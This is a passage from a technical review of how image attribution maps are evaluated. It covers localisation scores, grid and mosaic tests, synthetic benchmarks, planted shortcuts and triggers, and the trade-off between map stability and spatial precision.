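Here τ is the cutoff, B is the human box, and box(M, τ) is the tightest box around the largest connected area above the cutoff. Where they had outlines instead of boxes, they combined all cutoffs into one number:

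PxAP = Σₗ precision(τₗ) × (recall(τₗ) − recall(τₗ₋₁))

Precision is the share of marked pixels that lie on the object, and recall is the share of the object that is marked. The sum runs from the highest cutoff to the lowest. The example map scores 0.82 and a uniform map scores 0.25, so this measure counts the faint object pixels that IoU at half the maximum excluded.

With equal tuning, none of the five later methods improved much on CAM, which was still the best of the six on ImageNet. A simple baseline that trained on the annotated images, instead of using them to choose settings, did better than all of them. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) reach the same conclusion in an extended version of the study, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*.

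The five methods change how the network is built or trained, so the result does not directly cover Grad-CAM++ or LayerCAM, which explain an existing network. Choe and colleagues also left out gradient methods, because few researchers had tested them on these benchmarks. But the problem with cutoffs applies to any method, because a comparison at one fixed cutoff partly measures how well that cutoff suits each method's typical spread of scores.

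Scoring at the best cutoff is fairer but optimistic, because finding that cutoff requires the annotated boxes for the test images. In *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024) found that localisation was significantly worse when they chose the network using only class labels and the cutoff using only the image. When they validated on automatically generated boxes instead, localisation was about as good as with human-drawn boxes.

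Boxes introduce another distortion. Suppose a map marks a 50 × 50 object exactly, plus a line one pixel wide that runs 50 pixels out from one side. The pixel IoU is 0.98. The tightest box around the marked area is twice as wide as the object, so the box IoU is only 0.5.

### Negative scores

Many methods give negative scores to pixels that count against the class, and evaluators handle these differently. In another 4 × 4 image with a four-pixel object, one object pixel scores +1, one background pixel scores −1 and the rest score 0. The mass share is 1.00 if the evaluator discards negative scores and 0.50 if it takes absolute values. If the evaluator rescales the map to run from 0 to 1, every zero becomes 0.5 and the mass share drops to 0.31, close to the 0.25 of a uniform map.

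Trędowicz and colleagues count only positive scores, while Choe and colleagues rescale every map. Rescaling preserves the order of the pixels, so it does not affect the pointing game or rank accuracy. Taking absolute values can change both, because a strongly negative pixel may become the highest point in the map. A mass share is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states what happened to the negative scores.

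### Object size and coarse grids

A random point hits large objects more often than small ones. One correction is to divide the mass share by the object's share of the image, which gives 0.50/0.25 = 2 for the first example. But a perfect map would score 4 on that object and 1.67 on one that fills 60% of the image, so images with small objects would dominate an average of these ratios.

The same position error also lowers IoU more for small objects. If a map marks a region of the right size and shape but 10 pixels too far to one side, its IoU is 0.82 for an object 100 pixels square and 0.33 for one 20 pixels square. Coarse maps also limit the IoU that is possible for small objects. If an object 16 pixels square lies inside one 32-pixel Grad-CAM cell, even the best choice of cell gives an IoU of only 0.25.

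The pointing game's 15-pixel tolerance roughly offsets the imprecision of coarse maps. When software enlarges a coarse map, the peak usually lies near the middle of a cell, up to 16 pixels from the cell's nearest side. But the tolerance also makes random hits more likely. In a 224 × 224 image, the chance that a random point counts as a hit rises from 0.8% to 4.6% for a 20-pixel square and from 45% to 64% for a 150-pixel square. Scores with and without the tolerance are therefore not comparable, especially for small objects.

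The pointing game is fairly insensitive to how fine a map is. Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, blurred the Integrated Gradients maps of a ResNet-50 and found that the hit rate rose only from 81.72% to 82.12%. But when they multiplied each photograph by its map and measured how far the class score fell, blurring reduced the average fall from 97% to 45%.

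### Objects near the centre

A central blob does well in the pointing game because people tend to film their subject in the middle of the frame. In the video tests by Trędowicz and colleagues, it had a hit rate of 70%, the same as Integrated Gradients. Those tests used boxes around the hands and objects in 4,645 frames.

The table gives their other results for the same network, the small version of VideoMamba. The overlap column is the IoU between the top-scored quarter of the map and the boxes. The last column, which does not use the boxes, is the average class probability when patches are restored in order of their scores, minus the average when they are removed in that order. Higher is better in all three columns.

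| Method | Overlap with boxes | Mass share | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central blob (control) | 0.32 | Not reported | 0.101 |
| Random map (control) | 0.19 | 0.49 | −0.031 |
| LayerCAM | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.281 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.205 |
| MambaLRP | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.451 |
| READ | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.364 |

The blob scores higher than LayerCAM and Integrated Gradients on overlap and nearly matches READ. The random map's mass share implies that the boxes cover about half the frame. The highest possible overlap is therefore only about 0.25/0.49 = 0.51, reached when the marked quarter of the frame lies entirely inside the boxes.

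The best method depends on the measure. MambaLRP leads on overlap and in the pointing game, while READ leads on mass share, and this holds for all three network sizes that Trędowicz and colleagues tested. They did not report the blob's mass share. It would be close to the hit rate of 0.70 if the blob were very compact, and closer to 0.49 if it were broad. The mass shares of LayerCAM and Integrated Gradients may therefore be no better than the blob's.

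A map that fails to beat the blob can still contain information about the model. Integrated Gradients scores about twice as high as the blob in the last column, even though it is no better in the pointing game and worse on overlap. Marking the middle of the frame improves a map's score against the boxes, whether or not the network relies on what is there.

### When the object is not the evidence

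All of these measures assume that the network used the annotated object. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the pointing game, give an example where this assumption fails. Their classifier assigns tags to photographs, and its map for "father" mostly marks the child. This makes sense, because a nearby child distinguishes a father from other men. If the evaluator drew the box around the man, the map would count as a miss even though it is informative.

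Choe and colleagues model an image as patches that each show one cue, such as a duck's head, a duck's feet or water, and assume that the map gives each patch the exact probability of "duck" given its cue. They prove that a cutoff can separate the object from the background only if every object cue is at least as strongly associated with the class as every background cue. If the probability is 0.9 for the head, 0.6 for water and 0.4 for feet, any cutoff low enough to include the feet also includes the water, so the map can never match the duck's outline even though every value in it is correct.

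To fix this, they suggest adding training images of ducks with visible feet and of water without ducks. The resulting classifier would rely less on water, which is useful for drawing boxes, but retraining would not help someone who needs to know whether the existing classifier relies on water.

Vandersmissen and Oramas advise against judging explanations by localisation at all. For each of eight methods, they correlated pointing-game hits on individual ImageNet photographs with the photographs' scores on each of four measures that alter the image and record the network's response. For ResNet-50, 31 of the 32 correlations were between -0.22 and 0.22.

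The low correlations show that the pointing game measures something different, but not that the other measures are right. Maps that scored well on insertion tended to score poorly on deletion, with correlations of around −0.7. The pointing game's yes-or-no result also limits the correlation. If 90% of images are hits and the other scores are normally distributed, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.58. The father example and the duck proof are better reasons for caution, because they show how a correct map can fail.

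Hit rates in the study ranged from 80% for LRP to 93% for AdaSISE, which masks the image using the network's own feature maps. Vandersmissen and Oramas attribute LRP's lower hit rate to high scores around the edges of some images. They did not test a central blob, so it is unclear how much of any hit rate reflects information from the network.

### Scoring parts instead of whole objects

An outline of the whole object is a poor target when the classifier has to tell similar species apart. The classifier may need only the beak, and a map that marks only the beak would have a very low IoU with the whole bird. Kibria and Lafond use the 15 body parts annotated in each image of CUB-200, a set of 11,788 bird photographs. They divide the map's average score near these parts by its average score on the rest of the bird. A uniform map gets 1, and values above 1 mean that scores are higher near the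 parts.

They also compute the *earth mover's distance*, the least total movement of score needed to turn the map into a set of blobs around the annotated parts. Unlike the mass share, it distinguishes near misses from distant ones. If all the score is on a single background pixel, the mass share is 0 wherever that pixel is, but the distance is much smaller when the pixel is next to the beak than when it is in the corner of the image.

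Kibria and Lafond use these scores to compare networks rather than attribution methods. They first trained one vision transformer to write captions and another to classify, then trained both to classify birds. The caption-trained network's maps had more of their score on the annotated parts and less on the background, and this held for two attribution methods and several random seeds. They conclude that the caption-trained network relies less on the background.

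That conclusion holds only if the maps are faithful, which localisation scores cannot establish. One of the two methods, attention rollout, can produce maps that are nearly flat or have false peaks on empty background. The caption-trained network also responded more strongly when its high-scoring patches were masked, which is some evidence that its maps are faithful. A more direct test would be to cover the background in the same photographs and compare how far each network's class score falls.

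### Chest X-rays and radiologists

Saporta, Rajpurkar, Lungren and colleagues (2022) compared seven attribution methods with radiologists at locating ten common findings on chest X-rays. All seven did worse than the radiologists, as Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'*. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but the gap between its performance and theirs was largest on findings that were small or had complex shapes. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* says the methods may not be ready for wide use.

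A low score could come from the classifier, the attribution method or the cutoff, because the comparison tests all three together. Part of the size effect probably comes from Grad-CAM's grid, since a finding much smaller than one cell cannot have a high IoU. Radiologists also outline the whole finding, while a classifier may need only part of it, such as the borders of an enlarged heart.

The reason a map misses the disease matters little to a doctor who wants it to show where the disease is. The benchmark is good evidence that these maps should not be used to locate small findings. It is much weaker evidence about whether they are faithful to the classifier, because a faithful map of a classifier that relied on a hospital's printed annotations should miss the disease.

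The radiologists' outlines are now a public benchmark called CheXlocalize. *MedicalPatchNet* uses it to test a network that classifies an X-ray patch by patch, so the patch scores serve as the map. The study trains on 223,414 X-rays from 64,540 patients, using labels but no outlines. It compares this network with a standard EfficientNet-B0 explained by Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM. Because both the classifier and the attribution method differ, a better score could mean that the new maps are more accurate or that the new network relies more on the disease itself. Testing Grad-CAM on the patch-based network as well would help distinguish these explanations.

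### Human gaze as the target

An outline gives every part of the object equal weight, but people look at some parts more than others. Ayyar and colleagues therefore compared maps with records of where people looked, taken from the existing public dataset MexCulture. Its creators asked participants to identify the architectural style of Mexican buildings in photographs, and gaze maps are available for 284 of the images. Because the participants had nearly the same task as the classifier, their gaze is a better target than that of people looking at the pictures with no particular purpose.

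The table gives results for five methods. Similarity measures the overlap between the two maps by scaling each to sum to 1, then adding up the smaller of the two values at every pixel. AUC is the probability that a place where people looked scores higher than a place where they did not, so chance is 0.5. Ayyar and colleagues propose the filtered method in the first row.

| Method | Similarity | Correlation | AUC |
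|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered gradient-weighted attention | 0.667 | 0.489 | 0.807 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.655 | 0.458 | 0.788 |
| Attention rollout | 0.647 | 0.410 | 0.702 |
| AttnLRP | 0.551 | 0.417 | 0.615 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.567 | 0.388 | 0.573 |

Flat maps get relatively high similarity scores. If the scores in the first 4 × 4 example were a gaze map, a uniform attribution map would have a similarity of 0.59 to it. This may be why attention rollout comes within 0.02 of the best method on similarity but trails it by 0.105 on AUC.

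Rollout also scores higher than AttnLRP and Grad-CAM on AUC, although its map is the same for every class. A method can therefore agree fairly well with human gaze without explaining why the network chose one architectural style over another. The comparison also lacks a baseline map that highlights only the centre of the image. People tend to look there, which may account for some of the agreement.

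Ayyar and colleagues treat agreement with gaze as a measure of plausibility and test faithfulness separately, using deletion and insertion. AttnLRP scores slightly better than rollout on deletion (0.315 against 0.345, where lower is better), but rollout scores far better on insertion (0.848 against 0.552, where higher is better). Agreement with gaze cannot show which map is more faithful, because a person may recognise a colonial building from its doorway while the network recognises it from the texture of the stone.

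## Measuring spatial precision where the evidence is known by construction

An object outline shows where a person sees the object, which may not be the part of the image the network used. Researchers can avoid relying on outlines by controlling the image or the network, so that they know beforehand which pixels could have affected the answer. They join photographs into mosaics, build artificial scenes, or train networks to depend on a mark they added to the images.

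### The grid test

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, joined photographs of different classes into a square mosaic and computed a map for each class in it. The score for class c is the share of positive attribution that lands in the tile showing that class:

s_c = (sum of positive scores in the tile of class c) / (sum of positive scores in the whole mosaic)

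The score is the mass share, with a whole tile as the evidence region and negative attributions discarded. A perfect map scores 1. A uniform map scores 1/n² on an n × n mosaic, which is 1/4 on a 2 × 2 mosaic and 1/9 on the 3 × 3 mosaics that Böhle and colleagues used.

Control maps that do well against object boxes do badly on this test. A central blob covers the four tiles of a 2 × 2 mosaic equally and scores 1/4. Any map that is the same for every class averages exactly 1/n² over the classes in an n × n mosaic, because its shares across the tiles add up to 1. Edge drawings and attention rollout do not depend on the class, so they cannot beat chance.

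The network has to recognise each tile on its own, or the score will be random. Böhle and colleagues therefore picked images that the network scored highly for the correct class. Even so, the network may use evidence from more than one tile to score a class. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole mosaic, and global average pooling then combines evidence from every tile. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, show a mosaic with two breeds of dog in opposite corners. The occlusion map for one breed marks both dogs, because they share features such as fur that raise the score for either breed. The grid test counts the attribution on the second dog as an error, although it may be correct.

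### Disconnecting the tiles

Rao and colleagues removed this ambiguity by changing the network. In their DiFull set-up, each tile passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, the final layers that turn feature maps into class scores. The score for a class then depends only on its own tile, so any attribution elsewhere is an error. In DiPart, each head pools only the feature-map cells that correspond to its own tile, but the convolutional layers process the whole mosaic, so some information can still leak across tile borders. The two set-ups gave similar results.

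Rao and colleagues computed 2,000 maps per method on 2 × 2 mosaics of images that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. The top-left and bottom-right tiles show the same class, for example two butterflies. A method that marks anything resembling a butterfly will mark both, although only one can affect the score being explained.

Gradient methods were almost perfect on DiFull, because the gradient is exactly zero in a disconnected tile. Occlusion also did well, since covering a disconnected tile changes nothing. RISE located the right tile for about half of the images, but background noise from its random masks spoiled the other maps.

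Grad-CAM marked both butterflies. A map that marks both equally and leaves the rest of the image blank scores 0.5. LayerCAM avoided this error because it does not average the gradients. This matches the result of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, whose altered VGG-16 could not use the bottom of the image.

The failure does not carry over to an ordinary ResNet, where global average pooling feeds both butterflies into the class score, so a map that marks both is right. Averaging the gradients does harm in DiFull only because separate heads replace that pooling and make the gradients differ between tiles. The result is a reason for caution when using Grad-CAM on networks whose later layers treat positions differently, such as VGG-16 with its dense layers.

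A good DiFull score is also weak evidence that a method is precise. Guided Backpropagation scores well, although it mostly redraws whatever is in the connected tile. Rao and colleagues call a high score necessary but not sufficient, because the test cannot determine where within the correct tile the attribution belongs.

### Comparing methods at the same layer

On the ordinary grid test, Grad-CAM did well and the pixel-level gradient methods were close to chance. Rao and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair because Grad-CAM explains only the last part of the network, while a pixel-level gradient passes through all of it. They therefore computed every method at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer. To apply Integrated Gradients at a later layer, they treated the earlier layers as preprocessing and attributed the class score to the feature maps.

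At the last layer, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input scored about as well as Grad-CAM. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, found the same pattern on seven convolutional networks.

On five of those networks, the agreement follows from algebra. Gradient times input at the last layer is HiResCAM before its ReLU, which matches Grad-CAM on networks with global average pooling. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives the same map at that layer in these networks. The two VGG networks have more nonlinear layers after that point, so the agreement is an experimental finding only for those two. The identity still supports the main argument that much of Grad-CAM's advantage on the grid test comes from the layer rather than its formula.

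Rao and colleagues also blurred the pixel-level maps, which greatly improved Integrated Gradients. A model shows why this can work. Suppose each pixel's attribution is 0.1 in the right tile and minus 0.1 in the other three, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The test discards negative attributions, and the positive noise is spread almost evenly over the mosaic, so the expected score is only 0.30. Averaging the attributions over blocks of 100 pixels cuts the noise's standard deviation to 0.1 if the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, which raises the expected score to 0.81.

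On VGG11, blurred Integrated Gradients maps beat Grad-CAM. The best used a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of about 64 pixels, twice the width of a typical Grad-CAM cell and more than a quarter of the width of a tile. A map blurred this much can pick out the right tile but shows little about which pixels in it mattered. Blurring also raised the rank correlation between the two methods' scores from 0.34 to 0.80, so they tended to do well and badly on the same mosaics.

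Blurring gradient times input attributions helped on VGG11 but not on ResNet-18. Rao and colleagues suspected batch normalisation, which centres activations around zero and so makes the sign of a contribution unreliable. They tested a VGG11 with batch normalisation, and the benefit disappeared.

The 2023 study added layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which scored highest at every depth. But this depended on γ, a setting that gives extra weight to positive contributions. With γ at 0.01 or below, LRP located the tile poorly at the pixel level, while the common value of 0.25 worked well. Rao and colleagues explain that a rule dominated by positive contributions preserves the signs assigned by the last layer, so the pixel map keeps that layer's good localisation. Sixt and colleagues found that such rules lose information about the class in fine detail, which is compatible with this result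 because the grid test scores only the choice of tile. Rao and colleagues also show that rewriting a network in an equivalent form can make LRP assign relevance to pixels that have no influence on the output.

### Questions about rendered scenes

Artificial scenes can define the evidence region more finely than a tile. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) used a network that answers questions about rendered pictures of 3 to 10 geometric objects on a grey surface. For the question "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the evidence region is the sphere. A question about another object in the same picture moves the region to that object. The test has 39,761 such questions, and the network answered 98.2% of them correctly. A further 100,000 questions involve counting or comparing objects. For these, Arras and colleagues defined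 several alternative evidence regions because it is unclear which objects should count as evidence.

They scored maps by mass share and rank accuracy. LRP had the highest average mass share on the simple questions, at 0.85, followed by Excitation Backprop, which is LRP with the z⁺ rule in every layer, at 0.80. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 and Guided Backpropagation 0.58. Grad-CAM and DeconvNet were by far the worst.

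The network might, in principle, use evidence outside the object, such as its shadow. Arras and colleagues checked this with questions about colour, which can be answered only from the object. The results for the three best methods improved by at most 0.02, which supports using the object as the evidence region for the other questions.

The ranking is less secure than the choice of region, because Arras and colleagues tuned each method on the same questions they used to score it. Integrated Gradients had a mass share of only 0.27 with a black reference input, but 0.71 with the average colour of the training images. That colour is grey, like the background, so the method gives most of the background almost no attribution, whatever the network did there. With this reference, more than 90% of the attribution fell on any of the objects, as it did for LRP, and Integrated Gradients was clearly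 worse than LRP only at picking the right one.

Tuning also covered how to combine the three colour channels, and summing their squares gave the best mass share. Squaring can raise a mass share without adding any information. If one object pixel scores 3 and three background pixels score 1 each, the mass share is 3/6 = 0.50. After squaring it is 9/12 = 0.75, although the pixels rank in the same order. Grad-CAM maps have no colour channels and did not get this boost, but Grad-CAM also did badly on rank accuracy, which squaring does not affect.

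The network's architecture is a more likely cause. The network compares pairs of positions in its last feature maps instead of averaging each map, so the gradients differ from cell to cell. Arras and colleagues blame Grad-CAM for diluting these gradients by averaging them. Like the DiFull result, this one is weak evidence about how Grad-CAM performs on a ResNet.

This benchmark may be an easier test for LRP than usual, because the question enters the network before the final layers and changes what they compute. The map can therefore move to the right object even if the propagation rule does not depend on the answer being explained. The benchmark does not compare maps for two different answers to the same question, the comparison on which Sixt and colleagues found that the z⁺ rule fails.

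### Two networks, one image

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) introduces BAM, a benchmark that doesn't require knowing exactly which pixels matter. BAM pastes objects from ten classes, such as dogs and backpacks, into scenes from ten other classes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Yang and Kim trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene. Without the pasted object, the object classifier's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, about chance for ten classes, while the scene classifier's rose slightly. The object matters far more to the object classifier than to the scene classifier.

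The *model contrast score* is the average attribution on the object for the object classifier, minus that for the scene classifier. Grad-CAM scored highest among the methods that produce maps. Only TCAV scored higher, and it produces no map because it rates how much a whole concept, such as "dog", matters to a class. Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly changed between networks.

This score favours dense maps. Suppose two methods mark the object for the first network and nothing for the second. The one that gives every object pixel a score of 1 has a contrast of 1, while the one that gives a score of 1 to a scattered 5% of those pixels has a contrast of 0.05, even though all of its attribution is in the right place. Grad-CAM's lead over pixel-level methods may partly be due to its broad blobs.

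Two other scores measure false positives and are less affected by this problem. The *input dependence rate* uses the scene classifier, for which the pasted object matters less than the scenery it hides. It is the share of images in which the map gives the object less attribution than the same area had before the object was pasted in. The *input independence rate* adds a dog whose pixels an optimiser has adjusted so that it barely changes the class scores. It is the share of images in which attribution in that area changes by less than 10%.

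Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best on both. In over 80% of images, most other methods gave the irrelevant dog much more attribution than the scenery it replaced. Multiplying by the pixel values is a likely cause for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. However, equal class scores do not prove that the network ignores the dog. The dog's head could raise a score by 2 while its body lowers it by 2. Yang and Kim kept only positive attributions, so a correct map would still mark the head.

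### Taking parts away

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, render cartoon birds with five removable parts: beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. Each of the 50 species has its own combination of parts. To estimate how much a part matters, such as the beak, they render the same bird without it and record the drop in the class score. They add up the attribution on each part and correlate these totals with the drops.

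Hesse and colleagues include birds with missing parts in the 50,000 training images so that these altered birds are familiar to the network. For a bird without a beak, every species that matches the remaining parts counts as correct.

Like occlusion, Hesse and colleagues' part scores miss evidence that has a substitute. The 50 species are a random draw from 2,592 possible combinations of parts, so few of them differ in only one part. By a simple probability calculation, removing one part should leave 86% to 96% of the species identifiable, depending on the part. A network could therefore use the beak but still identify most species without it. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate treats each part separately, but say that attribution maps do too.

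They add other measures that allow for substitutes. One takes every set of parts sufficient to identify the species, finds the set that best matches the map, and checks how much of that set the map marks. Another compares maps for different species, since each map should mark the parts belonging to its own species. In all, they score 24 combinations of network and explanation method, including some whose explanations are not heat maps. They warn that comparing such different kinds of explanation is not entirely fair.

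More recently, Domeniconi and colleagues placed circles, squares and triangles, either filled or empty, on crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Some shapes are very small, which makes the test hard for coarse maps. The correct map is the shape itself, which assumes that the network uses all of the shape and nothing else. This assumption is reasonable for ruling out the background but less so for scoring detail, because a network can recognise a triangle from its corners and may need to look at the space inside a circle to tell whether it is filled.

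### Planted shortcuts

Another approach keeps ordinary photographs but changes what predicts the label. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), Zhou, Booth and colleagues modify datasets this way so that they know which features a network must use.

In a simple case, each photograph is given one of two labels by coin toss, then stamped with a small watermark that differs between the labels. A network that ignores the watermark will get 50% of new photographs right. A network that gets 95% right must be using the watermark on at least 90% of them, because it can only guess on the rest. A good saliency map should then mark the watermark on most photographs. Zhou, Booth and colleagues found several deficiencies in saliency maps and in two other kinds of explanation, and recommend testing new methods this way before deployment.

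The evaluator in such a test knows where to look, but a developer checking a real classifier usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks that verifiably relied on planted artefacts and tested whether explanations would reveal an artefact the user did not know about. Attribution maps were ineffective, as were explanations based on concepts and on influential training images. They did especially badly on artefacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background.

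Blur is hard for any heat map to explain because a map shows where the evidence is, not what it is. Even a perfect map would mark the background, and a user could easily conclude that the network relied on the scenery rather than the blur.

Attribution maps also raised false alarms, suggesting that a network relied on an artefact when it did not. When shortcuts are uncommon, most alarms can be false. For example, if 10% of networks have a particular shortcut, and maps point to it in 80% of those networks and 30% of the others, only 8 of every 35 alarms (23%) would be real.

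*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. It compares explanations from networks with and without the planted shortcut. If the two sets differ reliably, the explanations contain information about the shortcut. But a developer with one suspect network has no clean network to compare it with, and has to notice the problem from the maps alone. Both conclusions can therefore be true, because people can overlook evidence that the maps contain, as Lapuschkin and colleagues at first overlooked the padding in the aeroplane maps.

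### Planted triggers

A trojaned network gives an attacker's chosen answer whenever a trigger, such as a small patch, appears in the image. Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested whether 16 attribution methods from the Captum software library would mark such triggers. They measured the average absolute difference between each method's map and a mask that is 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere, and compared the results with those for an edge drawing and a blank map.

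Most methods usually beat the edge drawing, but all except occlusion lost to the blank map on nearly every image. Occlusion is one of the oldest and simplest methods.

A map can score worse than a blank map even when almost half of its attribution falls on the trigger. The blank map is wrong by 1 on every trigger pixel and right everywhere else. If all scores are between 0 and 1, any other map reduces this total error by the amount of attribution it puts on the trigger and increases it by the amount it puts elsewhere. It therefore beats the blank map exactly when its mass share on the trigger is above 0.5.

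Suppose the trigger covers 5% of the image, and a map scores the trigger 1 and everything else 0.06. The map's average error is 0.057, slightly worse than a blank map's 0.05, even though the trigger is obvious to anyone viewing the map. Its mass share is 0.47, more than nine times a uniform map's 0.05.

Casper similarly notes that a map can alert a person to a trigger without covering all of it. He adds that a blank map is still a weak baseline, since a map marking only a single trigger pixel would beat it. Both points are right, and they show that the benchmark mainly measures how little a map marks outside the trigger. The edge drawing is an even weaker baseline, because making it fainter would usually improve its score.

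Occlusion is well suited to this test. Covering the trigger removes the evidence for the attacker's chosen answer, while covering other parts of the image changes the output little, so most of the map stays near zero. Occlusion's main failure is missing evidence that has a substitute elsewhere in the image, and the trigger has none.

### How far the results carry over

The next table compares how five methods did on four of these tests, with each method at its usual layer.

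| Method | Grid test | DiFull | CLEVR-XAI | BAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | High | Marks both copies of a class | Among the two worst | Highest contrast of any map, few false positives |
| Input gradient | Near chance | Near perfect | Behind Guided Backpropagation | Low contrast, few false positives |
| Integrated Gradients | Near chance | Near perfect | Third | Often marks the irrelevant dog |
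| Guided Backpropagation | Near chance | Near perfect | Fourth | Hardly changes between networks |
| LRP | Highest, with suitable rules | Near perfect | First | Not tested |

Grad-CAM's ranking changes most between tests. It does well where the evidence region is large, such as a tile or an object at least a third as wide as the scene, and where the network ends in global average pooling. It does badly on CLEVR-XAI, where objects can be small and which uses a different type of network. Developers should therefore give most weight to the test that best matches their network and the size of the evidence they expect.

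Yang and Kim defend artificial tests by arguing that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones. This argument is convincing when the cause of the failure also applies to real networks, such as multiplying the map by the image, but less convincing when the special set-up causes the failure, as happens when DiFull removes the pooling layer of a ResNet.

The network may also not have learned what the designer of the images intended. *XAI-Units* (2025) points out that an imperfectly trained network may rely on other features, and that equally accurate networks can use different ones. It therefore favours handcrafted networks, whose designers choose the weights and can work out the correct attributions. The evidence is known most firmly in these networks, but they are the least like the large trained classifiers that people want to explain. BAM and FunnyBirds instead train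 a network normally, then remove objects or parts to check what it uses. Other benchmarks could easily include the same check, for example by changing the background of a *Where's Waldo?* image and confirming that the class score stays the same.

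## Studies that measure stability and precision on the same maps

Users usually want a map that is both stable and spatially precise. Averaging seems to make maps more stable but less precise, because it cancels noise but also spreads scores across the edges of the regions the map marks. Several studies have scored both properties on the same maps, and their results show that the two goals do conflict, though the conflict depends heavily on the measures used.

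### When averaging costs precision

Suppose an object 64 pixels square sits in the middle of a 224 × 224 image. A map gives each object pixel a score of 1 and each background pixel a score of 0, then adds independent noise to every pixel. The noise is strong enough that two maps of the same image have a Pearson correlation of 0.10. The user then smooths the map by replacing each pixel's score with the average over a square around it. The mass share below is the fraction of the total positive score that falls inside the object, which would be 0.08 for a uniform map.

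| Width of the averaging square | Correlation between two maps | Mass share on the object |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel (no averaging) | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 8 pixels | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| 16 pixels | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| 32 pixels | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| 64 pixels | 0.99 | 0.54 |

Averaging over squares up to about 16 pixels wide improves both stability and precision, because it removes noise that had put positive scores on the background. Beyond that width, little noise is left to remove and averaging mainly moves score off the object, so the trade-off starts only once the map is already fairly stable. Rao and colleagues saw the initial improvement when they blurred Integrated Gradients maps and the maps' grid-test scores rose.

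Averaging reduces spatial precision more for small objects. Even without noise, averaging over a 32-pixel square leaves 77% of the score on an object 64 pixels wide, but only 25% on one 16 pixels wide.

SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies of the photograph instead of over neighbouring pixels. It loses detail because the network cannot respond reliably to features fainter than the added noise. Kim and colleagues compared SmoothGrad with the plain gradient on 752 ImageNet photographs with object outlines. SmoothGrad raised the pointing-game hit rate from 65% to 89% on ResNet-50 and from 79% to 85% on VGG16. A second localisation score, based on how much of the map falls on the object, rose from 0.370 to 0.396 on ResNet-50 but fell from 0.394 to 0.363 on VGG16. Stability hardly changed on either network.

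### The same method at three resolutions

None of these studies tests whether Grad-CAM's lead in FASS comes from its coarse grid. That would require averaging every pixel-level map over the same 7 × 7 cells before scoring stability. Two of the studies provide related evidence.

Kim and colleagues computed their own method, Sharing Ratio Decomposition, at three resolutions. They enlarged all the maps to image size before scoring them. Lower stability scores are better.

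| Grid | Stability, VGG16 | Stability, ResNet-50 | Hit rate, VGG16 | Hit rate, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 0.595 | 0.600 | 94.5% | 94.6% |
| 28 × 28 | 0.406 | 0.375 | 94.8% | 95.2% |
| 224 × 224 | 0.099 | 0.104 | 92.5% | 95.3% |

The finest maps were the most stable, although averaging would be expected to make coarser maps more stable. LayerCAM showed the same pattern on ResNet-50, where its score improved from 0.734 on the 7 × 7 grid to 0.486 on the 28 × 28 grid (lower is more stable). Grad-CAM, at 0.757, was among the least stable methods.

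The way the maps are scaled may explain much of this. Suppose the scores in a coarse map and a fine map follow the same exponential distribution, in which most scores are small and a few are large. The largest of 49 independent scores in the coarse map is about 4.5 times the mean, while the largest of 50,176 in the fine map is about 11.4 times the mean. If the software divides each map by its maximum, typical scores are about 2.5 times larger in the coarse map, so the same percentage change produces a distance about 2.5 times larger.

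On VGG16, Grad-CAM and the plain gradient had similar sparseness (0.466 and 0.494), a measure of how concentrated a map is, but Grad-CAM's stability score was 3.2 times as high. If the stability score is a distance between maps, scaling could account for most of that gap. Scaling would not fully explain the sixfold difference between the coarsest and finest versions of Sharing Ratio Decomposition on ResNet-50. Still, these results are weak evidence that coarse maps are unstable, and Kowsar and colleagues' similar finding for Grad-CAM has the same weakness.

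### Certifying individual pixels

Anani and colleagues avoid the scaling problem by using only the order of the scores. They also replace the estimate from random changes with a guarantee. Their procedure works with any attribution method:

1. Compute a map and label the top K% of pixels 1 ("important") and the rest 0.
2. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image, compute a new map and label its pixels the same way. Repeat this many times.
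3. If a pixel gets the same label with a probability above a threshold τ, certify that label.
4. Otherwise abstain, which means making no claim about the pixel.

The certified labels then stay the same for any change to the image smaller than the radius

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared values. Anani and colleagues use σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, so R = 0.15 × 0.674 = 0.10. The guarantee applies to the labels obtained by averaging over the noise, not to the map of the original photograph.

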